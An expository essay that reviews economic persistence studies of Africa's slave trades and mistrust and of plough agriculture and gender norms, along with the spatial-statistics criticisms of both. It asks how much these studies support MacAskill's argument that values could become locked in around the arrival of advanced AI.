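# Economic Studies of Cultural Persistence as Evidence for Long-Run Value Lock-in

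## The lock-in argument and the evidence it borrows from economics

Cultural persistence is the survival of differences in beliefs, norms or habits between groups long after the circumstances that produced them have gone. For about a quarter of a century, economists have studied it statistically by matching historical records of trade, farming or violence to modern surveys. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) linked Africa's slave trades to lower trust among the descendants of the groups that suffered them. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) linked past plough farming to less equal gender norms today. Some writers on the long-term future follow this work because they want to know whether the values that prevail when very capable AI arrives could stay in force for thousands or even millions of years.

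Value lock-in is a state in which a set of values is very likely to keep shaping the world for an extremely long time. The idea is central to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which uses the term for the event that brings this state about. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, examples would include the founding of a world government, or the rise of a dominant artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do) that executes a fixed set of rules. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the idea more strictly, as the point at which the values that control actions stop changing. MacAskill's own definition requires only that the values persist, and it allows several value systems to be locked in side by side.

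MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which a glassblower can still shape but which may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) splits this idea into claims that can be disputed separately: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". Studies of old shocks bear on the third claim, but they can't show whether society is plastic now.

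In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill puts the chance of value lock-in at more than 80 per cent at some time, provided civilisation lasts that long, and more than 10 per cent this century. He adds that one could very reasonably hold quite different views.

Duration matters so much here because of how longtermists add up value. Longtermism is the position that the morally best option is often the one with the best long-term consequences. What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials* describe a framework for judging such consequences that MacAskill and Aron Vallinder devised and Teruji Thomas developed further. It multiplies three quantities:

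value of an action = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is the average value per unit of time of the state of affairs an action brings about, and persistence is how long that state lasts. Contingency is the share of that time in which the state would not have existed without the action. A reform that adds one unit of value a year is worth 50 units if it lasts fifty years and a million if it lasts a million years. But if someone else would have made the same reform a century later, only the first hundred years count. Contingency is then one in ten thousand, and the million-year reform is worth only 100 units. An action therefore has enormous long-run value only if its effects last and would not have come about anyway.

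Most actions probably fail that test because their effects eventually stop making a predictable difference to the far future. For reasons of this kind, Thorstad suggests in *The scope of longtermism* that long-term effects may decide fewer choices than many longtermists suppose. Harris's *Summary* of the paper distinguishes two such reasons. Effects may not persist, which Thorstad calls rapid diminution, or they may persist in ways that nobody can foresee, which he calls washing out. A well-documented shock that shifted people's values in a known direction, and whose mark is still visible centuries later, would be a counterexample to both, and economists seem to have found some.

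### How a persistence study works

A persistence study uses statistics to link an event or practice of the distant past to differences between groups or places today. In *Persistence*, a review of seven such papers, Jaime Sevilla (2021) found that most follow the same three steps. The researchers look for a correlation between the old event and a present trait, then try to show that the event caused the trait and that culture carried the effect between generations.

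One invented example can illustrate all three. A country has forty mountain valleys. Two centuries ago, raiders attacked some of them many times and others hardly at all. In a survey today, the inhabitants rate how much they trust their neighbours from 0 to 10.

To find the correlation, a researcher fits a straight line through the forty points:

trust = a + b × number of raids

The number b is the regression coefficient. If b is −0.2, each additional raid is associated with trust 0.2 points lower. Raiding might not be the cause. Perhaps the raiders kept to the valleys near the main road, and the road itself lowers trust by bringing strangers through. So the researcher adds distance from the road as a control variable, and b now reflects differences between valleys equally far from the road. Suppose b shrinks to −0.12.

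Controls can also bias an estimate. If the raids left some valleys poor, raiding might have lowered trust partly by lowering present income, and controlling for income hides that part of the effect. If some other factor affects both income and trust, controlling for income can even create a link between raiding and trust where none exists. A study's defenders and critics often disagree mainly about which controls to include.

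A coefficient measured in survey points per raid can't be compared directly with one that relates ploughs to women's employment. Researchers therefore convert coefficients into a standardised effect, β, which is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a change of one standard deviation in the cause. (The standard deviation measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average.) If the standard deviation across the valleys is 5 for raids and 1.5 for trust, β is −0.12 × 5 / 1.5, or −0.4. In an equation with only one cause, the square of β is the share of the variation associated with that cause, so a β of 0.3 would leave 91 per cent of the variation unexplained.

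β also describes differences between valleys and nothing more. Trust might have doubled everywhere since the raids ended, and the raided valleys could still trail the others by the same margin.

Even a strong correlation may be spurious. Sevilla lists multiple testing and spatial autocorrelation among the hazards. Multiple testing means trying many outcomes or analyses, which raises the chance that one looks significant by luck. Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, which can make unrelated variables look correlated.

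The second step is to establish that the raids caused the mistrust. Today's mistrust cannot have caused raids two hundred years ago, but the two could share a common cause. Quarrelsome valleys may have been both easier to raid and less trusting all along. To rule this out, the researcher wants an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause. Suppose a landslide happened to block the passes into ten of the valleys during the raiding years, and those valleys suffered on average four fewer raids than the rest. If trust there is now 0.4 points higher, and the landslide could have affected trust only through the raids, each raid lowered trust by 0.4 / 4, or 0.1 points. Two-stage least squares, the usual method in these papers, generalizes this calculation.

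The researcher can check from the data whether the landslide reduced raiding. The other condition, that it affected trust in no other way, is mostly a matter of judgement. Ten years without trade might also have changed the habits of the blocked valleys, in which case the estimate mixes the effects of isolation and safety. Where there is no historical instrument, Sevilla's second-best option is to take a causal story from accepted theory and test it under many different sets of controls, though an important control may still be missing.

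The remaining question is how the distrust persisted. Cultural transmission is the passing on of beliefs, norms and values, chiefly from parents to children, as distinct from the survival of laws and institutions. People in the raided valleys might be less trusting because their parents taught them caution, or because the raids left behind corrupt courts that do not deserve trust. To tell these explanations apart, researchers look at people who have moved. Families from all forty valleys now live in the capital, under the same courts and police. If those whose ancestors came from the raided valleys still trust less, they must have brought something with them. Sevilla considers such comparisons, usually of the children of immigrants, the best test available, but notes that they cannot separate upbringing from anything else parents hand down, including genes.

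### The argument in five premises

With these pieces in place, the inference from economic history to AI runs as follows.

1. Shocks in the past changed what people valued or believed.
2. The change outlived its cause.
3. Culture carried it.
4. So values set at a formative moment can last long after that moment has passed.
5. Advanced AI may create another such moment, and may make the values set then last far longer than any before them.

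The conclusion is that whoever influences values around the arrival of advanced AI may influence a very long future.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about history, and persistence studies address each of them. The section "What the slave trade and plough studies measured and found" presents the evidence for these premises, and "Whether the findings survive statistical challenge" covers criticism of that evidence. "From persistence over centuries to lock-in under AI" covers premises 4 and 5.

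The studies could give the argument only limited support, for two reasons. First, a handful of sound cases would establish premise 4, that values *can* last, but lock-in requires that values be *very likely* to last. Estimating that likelihood requires knowing how often old shocks left no trace, which is hard to learn because most published studies report shocks that did leave one. Second, premise 5 depends little on the studies, which would add only a precedent. Someone who rejected all of them could still believe that AI will make values durable, for reasons that concern software rather than how parents pass values to their children.

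### Who relies on the studies

The five premises are a reconstruction, and *What We Owe the Future*, the best-known case for worrying about lock-in, does not rest on either of the two studies. MacAskill explains why in a note to his chapter on lock-in. An earlier draft discussed what he calls "striking claims" from persistence research, including claims about long-term harms from slavery, for which he cites Nunn and Wantchekon and an earlier paper by Nunn on slavery and income. Criticism of the field's methods, chiefly by the economist Morgan Kelly, then led him to commission a quantitative review from Sevilla. After the review, he was not confident enough in the persistence findings to include them. His doubt was about their reliability, since he still calls the literature "highly relevant" to the persistence of values and points readers to a reply by one of its proponents.

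The plough study has an even weaker connection to *What We Owe The Future*. The book's bibliography lists both slave-trade papers but not the plough study by Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn. Their study appears only as one of the seven papers Sevilla reviewed, in a document the book's website offers as supplementary reading.

MacAskill instead used ancient China as his example of the persistence of values, as a review in The Philosopher observes. During the Warring States period, Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and Daoists competed for influence. The Qin dynasty, which drew on Legalist thinkers, burned books and executed scholars. Under the Han dynasty that followed, the Confucians slowly became dominant. The notes to What We Owe The Future rely on the historian Liang Cai, who counted six Confucians among the leading officials during Emperor Wudi's half-century of rule and twelve during the later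 Emperor Xuan's twenty-five years. Confucianism later became the philosophy of Chinese public life and government.

MacAskill connects this history to the present with the World Values Survey, an international poll in which countries with a Confucian heritage form their own cluster, strongly secular but only average on self-expression values. He calls the survey evidence "suggestive but not conclusive", which seems right. The Chinese case covers about two thousand years, far longer than the slave-trade or plough studies. But it is a single case, chosen because the values lasted, with no control variables and no instrument. Confucians also held high office, so we cannot tell from this case how much the values lasted because families passed them on and how much because the state upheld them.

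MacAskill's other large historical example, the British campaign against slavery, supports a different factor in the formula: contingency, the possibility that history might have gone otherwise. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have thought it unalterable until a small group of London activists began to organise in the late 1780s. The example provides little evidence of how long a change lasts. MacAskill is careful even about contingency, recording in his notes that the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who had used the word "accident" for abolition in print, took it back in conversation because abolition had many causes.

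Sevilla's review explicitly connects persistence research with concern for the far future. He wanted to learn whether cultural interventions, such as getting people to value truth and cooperation more, could be an effective way to influence the long-term future. He concluded that the seven papers together give "moderate evidence" of long-term causal effects that pass through parentage, but he found too little evidence to decide whether such effects hold steady or fade with time. He called that question one of "paramount importance from a longtermist perspective", since the answer might matter more than anything else to the cost-effectiveness of trying to change a culture permanently.

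## What the slave trade and plough studies measured and found

### The slave trades and trust

In the early years of Africa's slave trades, most captives were taken in wars and large raids. Later, people were increasingly at risk from those they knew, because anyone who could trick or overpower an acquaintance could trade him for guns and iron weapons. In the 1840s the German missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Freetown, Sierra Leone, how they had been enslaved. Just over 40 per cent had been kidnapped, just under 25 per cent captured in war, almost 20 per cent sold by relatives or friends, and 16 per cent condemned to slavery by courts.

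Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, drew a hypothesis about culture from this history. They think of culture as rules of thumb that save people from judging every case afresh. Where a neighbour or a cousin might sell someone into slavery, mistrust served people better than trust, so it would have spread, and parents would have taught it to their children. If this rule outlived the trade, the descendants of heavily raided groups should be less trusting today, even towards their own relatives. They should also be warier of local leaders, since chiefs were often slave traders.

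The data on trust come from the 2005 Afrobarometer, a survey of representative samples in 17 sub-Saharan countries. About 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups said how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council, members of their own ethnic group and members of other ethnic groups. The answers run from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). Trust in neighbours averaged 1.74, with a standard deviation of 1.01 (Nunn and Wantchekon 2010, web appendix). The survey did not cover Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo or their neighbours in West-Central Africa, where slavers were also active.

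Slave exports were harder to measure because shipping records count captives by the port they left, and many came from far inland. *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (Nunn 2007) therefore combines the shipping records with documents that note slaves' ethnic identities. These documents cover 80,656 people from the Atlantic trade and 21,048 from the much smaller Indian Ocean trade. Nunn and Wantchekon used the same documents to divide each country's slave exports from 1400 to 1900 among its ethnic groups. They left out the Red Sea and Saharan trades because the ethnic records for those are too sparse.

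A large group could lose more people than a small one and still suffer less, so they divided each group's exports by the area of its land. (They would have preferred its population before the trade, but nobody knows it.) They then took logarithms, to stop a few very heavily raided groups from dominating the result. Their equation is, in words:

trust = α + β × ln(1 + slave exports / area) + personal traits + district traits + group traits + ε

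The term α takes a different value in each country, so β reflects only differences between people in the same country. The personal traits include age, sex, education, occupation, religion and living conditions. The district traits describe the local ethnic mix, and the group traits cover history before and under colonial rule. The term ε is whatever remains unexplained.

Without the group traits, β was negative for all five kinds of trust, from −0.10 for other ethnic groups to −0.16 for neighbours. The standard deviations of exposure and trust are all close to one, so these coefficients are nearly the same as standardised effects. The most heavily raided group in the sample scores 3.66 on the logarithmic scale. Its members would trust their neighbours about 0.58 points less than similar compatriots whose group lost nobody (3.66 × 0.159). In an alternative model in the appendix, one more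 unit of exposure lowers the chance that someone says they trust neighbours "a lot" by 6.2 percentage points. Overall, 28 per cent gave that answer.

That is a visible gap between groups, but knowing how badly the slave trades hit a person's ancestors would barely help you guess how trusting that person is. All the variables other than country together account for 5.4 per cent of the variation in trust in neighbours, and slave exports account for 16 to 27 per cent of that, or 0.9 to 1.5 per cent of the total. Much of the variation between individuals has nothing to do with ethnicity, though, and when Nunn and Wantchekon compared group averages instead, the standardised effect was 25 per cent larger.

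Causation might run the other way, if groups that were already mistrustful sold more of their own people. The correlation might also reflect colonial rule, which followed the slave trades and could have been harsher in the same places. Nunn and Wantchekon added controls for malaria, cities in 1400, precolonial political organisation, railways, explorers and missions, and the coefficient for trust in neighbours hardly changed (−0.166). Adding colonial population density, which is missing for some groups, made it −0.202.

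They also estimated how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to account for the whole effect, by comparing the coefficients with and without controls. For trust in neighbours, unmeasured causes would have to distort the estimate about four times as much as the basic controls do. The lowest ratio for any kind of trust was 2.6. These ratios are reassuring only if the controls are a fair guide to the unmeasured causes, and nobody has a measure of how trusting these groups were in 1400.

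The instrument was distance from the coast. Slavers sold their captives at the ports, and the raids spread inland from there, so groups that lived far from the sea lost fewer people. Like the landslide in the valley example, distance made some groups safer for reasons unrelated to their character. The effect on trust in neighbours estimated this way is −0.245, somewhat larger than the −0.202 from the ordinary regression, though chance could explain the difference.

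Living near the sea may affect trust in ways unrelated to the slave trade. Coastal peoples fished more, had more contact with Europeans and lived further from the old trade routes across the Sahara. Nunn and Wantchekon controlled for each of these and found similar results. They argue that the usual concern, that coastal groups had grown rich from overseas trade, hardly applies because most regions in the sample had no such trade before the slave trade. Excluding the East African coast, which did have such trade, made little difference to the results.

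They then looked at places without a slave trade of this kind. If living near the coast itself made people mistrustful, it should do so there too. In Africa, trust in local government rises with distance from the coast, with a coefficient of 0.00031. In ten Asian countries, the coefficient was 0.00001. A similar check, usually described as European although it included Chile, used data from Norway, Sweden, Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and showed no significant relationship either.

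These checks make it unlikely that a general effect of the sea explains the African pattern, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Nunn and Wantchekon calculate that a direct effect of 0.000056 would be enough for their 90 per cent confidence interval to include zero. They point out that this is eight times their Asian estimate. But the standard error of that estimate, its typical margin of chance error, is about 0.00009, so the Asian data can't rule out a direct effect of that size. Checks outside Africa also can't detect a peculiarity of African coasts, such as a form of colonial contact that the controls miss.

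To separate the effect of culture from that of bad institutions, Nunn and Wantchekon first looked at trust in the local council. When they controlled for whether respondents thought their councillors were corrupt, attentive and good at the job, the coefficient on slave exports fell by just under half, from −0.141 to −0.072. So part of the mistrust seems to be a response to how councils behave, or at least to how people think they behave.

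Their best evidence on culture comes from people who have moved. About 45 per cent of the sample live outside the historical territory of their ethnic group. Each of them has two exposures, that of their ancestors and that of the place where they now live. Someone from a heavily raided people may live in a town that the slavers never reached. Ancestry stands in for what people carry with them, and place for the institutions and neighbours around them. Nunn and Wantchekon put both into one equation:

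| Trust in | Ancestors' exposure | Present location's exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relatives | −0.155 | −0.045 |
| Neighbours | −0.182 | −0.045 |
| Local council | −0.100 | −0.045 |
| Own ethnic group | −0.169 | −0.043 |
| Other ethnic groups | −0.090 | −0.047 |

Ancestry has four times the effect of place on trust in neighbours, and about twice the effect on trust in other ethnic groups. Both ancestry and place have statistically significant effects throughout. Nunn and Wantchekon conclude that at least half of the slave trades' effect on trust operates through norms and beliefs.

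Inherited temperament could explain some of that half. Slavers may have caught the more trusting people and left the warier ones to have children, a possibility Nunn and Wantchekon acknowledge. The comparison also doesn't account for when people moved, so some may have grown up in their group's old territory and learned their caution from its institutions.

### The plough and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that differences in gender roles originated in how people farmed. In shifting cultivation, farmers clear new plots and work them with hoes and digging sticks. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, a strong grip and bursts of power to pull the plough or control the animal pulling it, which gives men an advantage. Ploughed fields also need less weeding, which was usually done by women and children, and working with oxen is hard to combine with looking after small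 children. Men therefore worked in the fields and women in the home. According to Boserup, people eventually came to see this arrangement as natural and kept that belief after they left farming.

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) first checked the historical part of this story using the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups compiled by the anthropologist George Peter Murdock. On a five-point scale of women's share in farming, societies with the plough scored 0.88 points lower than otherwise similar societies without it, a difference of nearly one standard deviation.

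To link those societies to people alive today, they matched each of 7,612 present-day languages to one of the Atlas groups. They then combined a map of the languages with a population map, whose cells are about a kilometre wide, to estimate the share (from 0 to 1) of each country's or district's people who descend from plough users.

"Traditional" covers a wide range of dates. Ethnographers observed 876 of the 1,265 groups between 1900 and 1950, and another 310 in the nineteenth century. The Atlas doesn't record when most plough societies adopted the plough. The study therefore can't establish how long the norms have lasted since the practice that produced them ended, and in some places it may have ended quite recently.

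Across 177 countries, a plough ancestry score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with female labour force participation that was 14.9 percentage points lower in 2000, after controlling for climate, farmland, livestock and the political and economic complexity of the ancestral societies. Average participation was 51 per cent. When present income was also controlled for, the gap was 12.4 points, a standardised effect of about −0.38, and plough ancestry accounted for 6 per cent of the variation between countries. This percentage is not comparable with the much smaller one for the slave trades, because country averages hide most of the differences between individuals.

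Women in countries with a plough tradition also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament, though the difference in seats was statistically significant only after controlling for income. With further controls for religion, oil, war, communism, family structure and other factors, the gap in labour force participation was still between 9 and 15 percentage points.

Europeans ploughed almost everywhere, so the theory can't explain differences within Western Europe. It also doesn't imply that gender roles stay fixed. Among American women aged 35 to 44, labour force participation rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970. Yet when Alesina and colleagues repeated their analysis with data from the 1950s and 1960s, they found a plough gap of similar size. The difference between countries persisted even though participation changed greatly in at least some of them.

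Comparing districts within a country is a more demanding test than comparing countries, which differ in many other ways. Using World Values Survey data, Alesina and colleagues found that plough ancestry had almost no effect on women's work when they compared districts of the same country (−0.2 points, against −17.7 when they compared districts across a whole continent). But people in districts with more plough ancestry were still more likely to agree that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders.

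The survey did not record each person's ethnicity, which may have blurred the result, so the researchers turned to censuses that did. These covered 4.5 million women in eight countries. Within the same district, women from plough-using groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, about a third of the gap between countries. The effect was significant in Bolivia, Chile, Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Uganda, but not in Mongolia or the Philippines. Alesina and colleagues have a plausible explanation for Mongolia, where even the groups that had ploughs lived mainly from their herds, but none for the Philippines. The women belong to only 150 ethnic groups, and those in Chile to only five, so the evidence is weaker than the sample size makes it look.

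Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. "On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" addresses this by using the suitability of ancestral lands for different crops as instruments. Wheat, barley and rye reward ploughing because farmers must prepare a lot of land in a short time. Sorghum, foxtail millet and pearl millet need less land, allow more time and tolerate thin or sloping soils. All six are cereals grown since the Neolithic and eaten in similar ways. The suitability figures, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, depend on soil and climate, not on what farmers chose to plant.

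As expected, groups on land suited to wheat, barley and rye were much more likely to plough. The estimated reduction in women's labour force participation grew to 21.6 percentage points. "On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" suggests that the ordinary estimate was too small because advanced societies were more likely to adopt the plough and are richer today, with more women in work.

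The problem with this larger figure is that its two instruments disagree about labour force participation; the p-value of the test for agreement rounds to 0.00. Land suited to sorghum and millet had no clear effect on plough use, yet it was associated with participation 18.9 points higher, so something other than the plough probably connects that land with women's work. If sorghum and millet are treated as a control, leaving wheat, barley and rye as the only instrument, the published coefficients imply an effect of −10.6 / 0.744, or about −14 points, close to the ordinary estimate. The instruments did not conflict for firm ownership or seats in parliament.

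To test whether culture transmitted the effect, Alesina and colleagues studied the children of immigrants in the United States. Women whose fathers came from countries with a full plough heritage were 4.4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than women whose fathers came from countries with none. The gap was 6.2 points where both parents came from the same country. Married women also worked less if their husband's parents came from a plough country.

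The outcome in Europe was an attitude about whether men have more right than women to scarce jobs. Children of immigrants with a plough heritage were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to say that men do. The European estimates shrink by about half without a control for income in the country of origin.

The paper divides these gaps by the corresponding ones in the wider population and attributes roughly 35 to 50 per cent of the plough's effect to culture. Among married women in America, the gap was 9 to 14 points, about as large as the one between countries, which would suggest a much higher share. Emigrants are not a random sample of their compatriots, and many settle among people from home, whose informal rules may account for some of the effect that the calculation attributes to parents. Most of the parents grew up in the old country, where laws and employers may have upheld the norm,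 so the comparison follows the norm through only one generation without that support.

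## Whether the findings survive statistical challenge

### How unrelated maps come to look related

The most serious criticism of both studies is that their standard errors are too small. The t statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error (its typical chance error). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. If the observations are independent, a t statistic of 2 or −2 has a p-value of about 0.05.

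Neighbouring places are rarely independent. Suppose the forty valleys from the earlier example lie in four groups of ten, and the valleys within each group are almost identical. Two groups suffered heavy raids, and two groups have low trust today for some unrelated reason. There are only six ways to pick two groups out of four, so the chance that the low-trust groups are exactly the raided ones, or exactly the other two, is one in three. With forty independent valleys, twenty raided and twenty with low trust, the chance of such a perfect match or mirror image would be about one in 69 billion. Counting forty observations where there are really four makes the standard error about three times too small (√10 ≈ 3.2), so a t-statistic of 1.2 comes out as 3.8.

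Kelly (2021), in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, showed that realistic but unrelated maps can appear strongly related. He generated pairs of maps of spatial noise, meaning random values that resemble those of their neighbours, took the values at the locations of historical African ethnic groups, and regressed one map on the other. Although the maps were unrelated, the t-statistic exceeded 3.8 in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a result needed a t-statistic of 6 to be significant at 5 per cent. The ordinary standard errors were a third of their proper size, so the sample was equivalent to about one independent observation for every nine it contained.

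Kelly's criticism weakens a study more when the study's variables change smoothly across space. His simulation imitated a very smooth variable, the suitability of land for the tsetse fly. He estimated that 99 per cent of the variation left in that variable after controls was spatially structured, compared with 92 per cent for plough use and only 13 per cent for slave exports. The simulation is therefore a better guide to the plough study than to the slave-trade study.

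A related problem is that many things differ between world regions or change steadily from north to south, and any two of them will be correlated. If Europe, Africa and South Asia differ both in their history of ploughing and in many other things that affect women's work, the estimated effect of the plough will include the effects of those other things unless the regression controls for them.

### Kelly's early tests

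Nunn and Wantchekon had anticipated the first problem by reporting standard errors calculated with Timothy Conley's method, which allows for correlation between nearby observations but treats any two beyond a cutoff distance as independent. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, objected that such cutoffs are far too short. He put theirs at three degrees, on a continent that spans about 70, so their standard errors leave out any correlation over longer distances. Even with a cutoff of 20 degrees, his noise regressions at African locations needed a t-statistic of about 3 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

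This objection may be weaker for slave exports than for most variables. In 2021 Kelly estimated that the spatial correlation in slave exports, after controls, had largely faded within 400 kilometres (between three and four degrees). He and Conley later estimated a much longer range after removing a different trend, so it is unclear how short the cutoff was relative to the true range.

Other corrections give widely varying results. When Kelly tried several of them, the t-statistic ranged from 0.9 to 2.5 for the plough study and from 0.8 to 8.2 for the mistrust study. He therefore preferred to test directly whether a historical variable explains the present better than noise does.

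His first attempt, in 2019, used the simplest regression from each of 27 studies. Noise outperformed plough use in 10 per cent of runs and slave exports in 7 per cent. Both rates narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold and are much higher than the published p-values. About a quarter of the 27 results held up.

The next round of tests looked worse for both studies. In *Understanding Persistence*, slides for an October 2020 talk, Kelly (2020) added controls for world region or for longitude and latitude, or left out areas with extreme values. These changes reduced the mistrust coefficient to 13 per cent of its original size and the plough coefficient to 41 per cent. With his corrected standard errors, the t-statistic fell from 5.4 to 0.3 for mistrust and from 3.9 to 1.4 for the plough.

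The mistrust result probably weakened because areas were dropped from the sample. Sevilla reports that Kelly found it depended on respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, but in later tests it easily survived controls for longitude and latitude.

In 2021 Kelly matched the noise to the spatial pattern of each study's own variables. Slave exports predicted mistrust better than nearly all of 10,000 noise simulations. The plough had a p-value of 0.03 when he simulated the cause and 0.06 when he simulated the outcome. He then controlled for broad trends in both studies and, for mistrust, dropped eight of the 157 districts because their slave exports were extreme. The p-values rose to 0.13 for the plough and 0.47 for mistrust. Since the mistrust result had held up so well against simulated noise, its weakness seems to come more from a few influential districts than from spatial noise.

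### Conley and Kelly's procedure

These tests left many choices to the critic, especially which trends to remove and which places to drop. Kelly then worked with Conley, whose correction he had criticised, to develop a procedure that makes more of these choices by rule. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly 2024) applied it to one leading regression from each of 30 studies. The *Journal of International Economics* published the article in 2025 under the title Kelly had used in 2019.

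The procedure starts by adding a smooth surface to the regression:

outcome = β × historical cause + controls + surface over the map + ε

To build the surface, Conley and Kelly lay a mesh over the map, with four strands in each direction for both studies discussed here. Each of the 16 crossings can raise or lower the surface. Using a formula that penalises complexity, they condense the resulting 16 variables into eight for mistrust and seven for the plough, which capture most of the variation. The coefficient β then reflects only differences between places that the surface does not explain.

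Next they calculate the standard errors by grouping the places into a few very large clusters, four for mistrust and three for the plough, and treating only the clusters as independent. With so few independent units, t has to reach about 3.2 for mistrust and 4.3 for the plough to be significant at 5 per cent.

Conley and Kelly use two further tests to check the result. In the placebo test, they replace the historical cause with noise that has the same spatial pattern, run the regression many times, and count how often the noise gives a larger t-statistic than the real cause. This also checks the standard errors. If they are right, the noise should look significant at the 5 per cent level in about 5 per cent of runs. In the synthetic-outcome test, they keep the real cause and replace the outcome with an artificial one made of a broad trend plus noise. If slave exports "explain" artificial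 trust about as well as they explain real trust, the original finding is poor evidence of an effect.

The p-values for the two studies were as follows. "Simple trends" means longitude, latitude, their squares and their product in the Africa study, and world region and distance from the equator in the plough study.

| Study and regression | Ordinary test | Placebo test | Synthetic-outcome test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
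| Mistrust, original | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Mistrust, simple trends | below 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| Mistrust, full procedure | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Plough, original | below 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| Plough, simple trends | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| Plough, full procedure | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Noise appeared statistically significant in 14 per cent of runs using the mistrust study's original regressions and 30 per cent of runs using the plough study's. Both studies therefore understated their standard errors, the plough study by much more.

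The mistrust result passes every test until the last stage. In the full procedure, its p-value is 0.74 even with standard errors that make no allowance for spatial correlation, so large clusters are not the reason it fails. The sample has more than 17,000 people, so the coefficient itself must have shrunk to almost nothing.

But in the last stage, Conley and Kelly also added indicators for three ethnic areas, Fon, Yoruba and Ibo, to represent the area around the big cities of southern Nigeria. Their published figures don't show whether the smooth surface or these indicators removed the effect. If the indicators did, the result is mostly a new version of Kelly's earlier point that the finding depends on one part of West Africa.

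The plough result weakens more gradually, and for a clearer reason. World region and distance from the equator together account for 63 per cent of the variation in plough ancestry, since Europeans ploughed almost everywhere and most Africans south of the Sahara did not. Controlling for region and latitude therefore discards most of the evidence. A defender can fairly reply that Boserup's theory was meant to explain these large differences. But the regions also differ in religion, law, family structure and much else. Alesina and colleagues controlled for several of these factors, but there are only a handful of regions to compare.

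Of the 30 studies, only two were still significant at 5 per cent after the full procedure. Conley and Kelly conclude only that the data are insufficient to determine the other effects, not that those effects are absent, and they warn that a failure in one regression need not extend to the others in the same paper. Their caution is warranted because the procedure can remove real effects. Slave raiding spread inland from the coast, so its true effect on trust would vary fairly smoothly across the map. The procedure would remove part of that effect along with the noise, so while it protects against false findings, it also misses some real ones.

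### Sevilla's replications

Sevilla reran the analyses on the original data when he could get it. For *Persistence*, he combined the two parts of the slave-trade study that he thought most important. He used the coastal instrument to estimate the effect of ancestors' exposure on trust in neighbours, controlling for the exposure of the place where people now live. The standardised effect was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.03.

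Leaving out respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria shrank the effect to −0.03, with a standard error of 0.04. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.05, so the estimate was no longer distinguishable from zero, but it was not clearly different from −0.10 either.

Those three countries supply 3,948 respondents, about a quarter of the sample, and one of them, Nigeria, is Africa's most populous country. Sevilla already suspected in his review that Kelly's criticism went too far. In November 2021, in a comment on *Persistence*, he accepted a reader's objection that it was unfair to treat the three countries as outliers, and he became more confident in the mistrust finding as a result.

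He was right that a quarter of the sample is not an outlier, but if the evidence comes mainly from one stretch of the West African coast, anything else peculiar to that coast could explain it. The residuals in Sevilla's own analysis also showed some sign of spatial correlation (p = 0.08), which he considered a reason for doubt.

The plough study did worse in his hands, first of all because of multiple testing. If a researcher tests m independent outcomes and reports the best p-value, the corrected value is:

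corrected p = 1 − (1 − p)^m

Sevilla counted five outcomes for the plough: women's work, firm ownership, political participation and two attitudes. His estimate of the plough's effect on women's work, using the crop instruments, had a p-value of about 0.035, which rises to 0.16 after correcting for the five outcomes. He made no correction for the slave trades, reasoning that all five kinds of trust came from one survey and were closely related. This apparent double standard makes no difference here, because the instrument estimate for mistrust would have stayed significant after correcting for as many as 13 outcomes.

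The formula overcorrects if the outcomes are related, as measures of gender roles surely are. Women's work was also the outcome that Boserup's theory most directly predicted, so Alesina and colleagues are unlikely to have found that result merely by testing five outcomes. The correction shows that the plough evidence is weak, but 0.16 is not an exact measure of its strength.

The immigrant comparisons have a more basic weakness, because their results depend on the income controls. Among daughters of immigrants in the United States, Sevilla found a link between plough ancestry and staying out of work only when he controlled for income (p = 0.047, or 0.21 after correction). Without that control, the p-value was 0.41. He could not reproduce the published European result, and the standardised effect on attitudes in the European data changed sign, from −0.16 with the income controls to 0.17 without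 them.

Controlling for income could be necessary, since richer countries differ in many ways that affect women's work. But it could also create a link where none exists, as in the valley example. Sevilla saw no way to decide between these possibilities, and concluded that if the plough does have an effect, it probably works mainly through something other than what parents hand down. This conclusion bears on the third premise of the lock-in argument, that culture carried the change.

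Sevilla also pooled the results of the papers he had reviewed. The average standardised effect was 0.28 for correlations (standard error 0.13) and 0.11 for causal estimates (standard error 0.02). He called the pooling "very naive". The papers study different causes and outcomes over different periods, there are few of them, and he suspected that some of the reported effects were exaggerated. For the correlations, he had also picked the results that best withstood his criticism.

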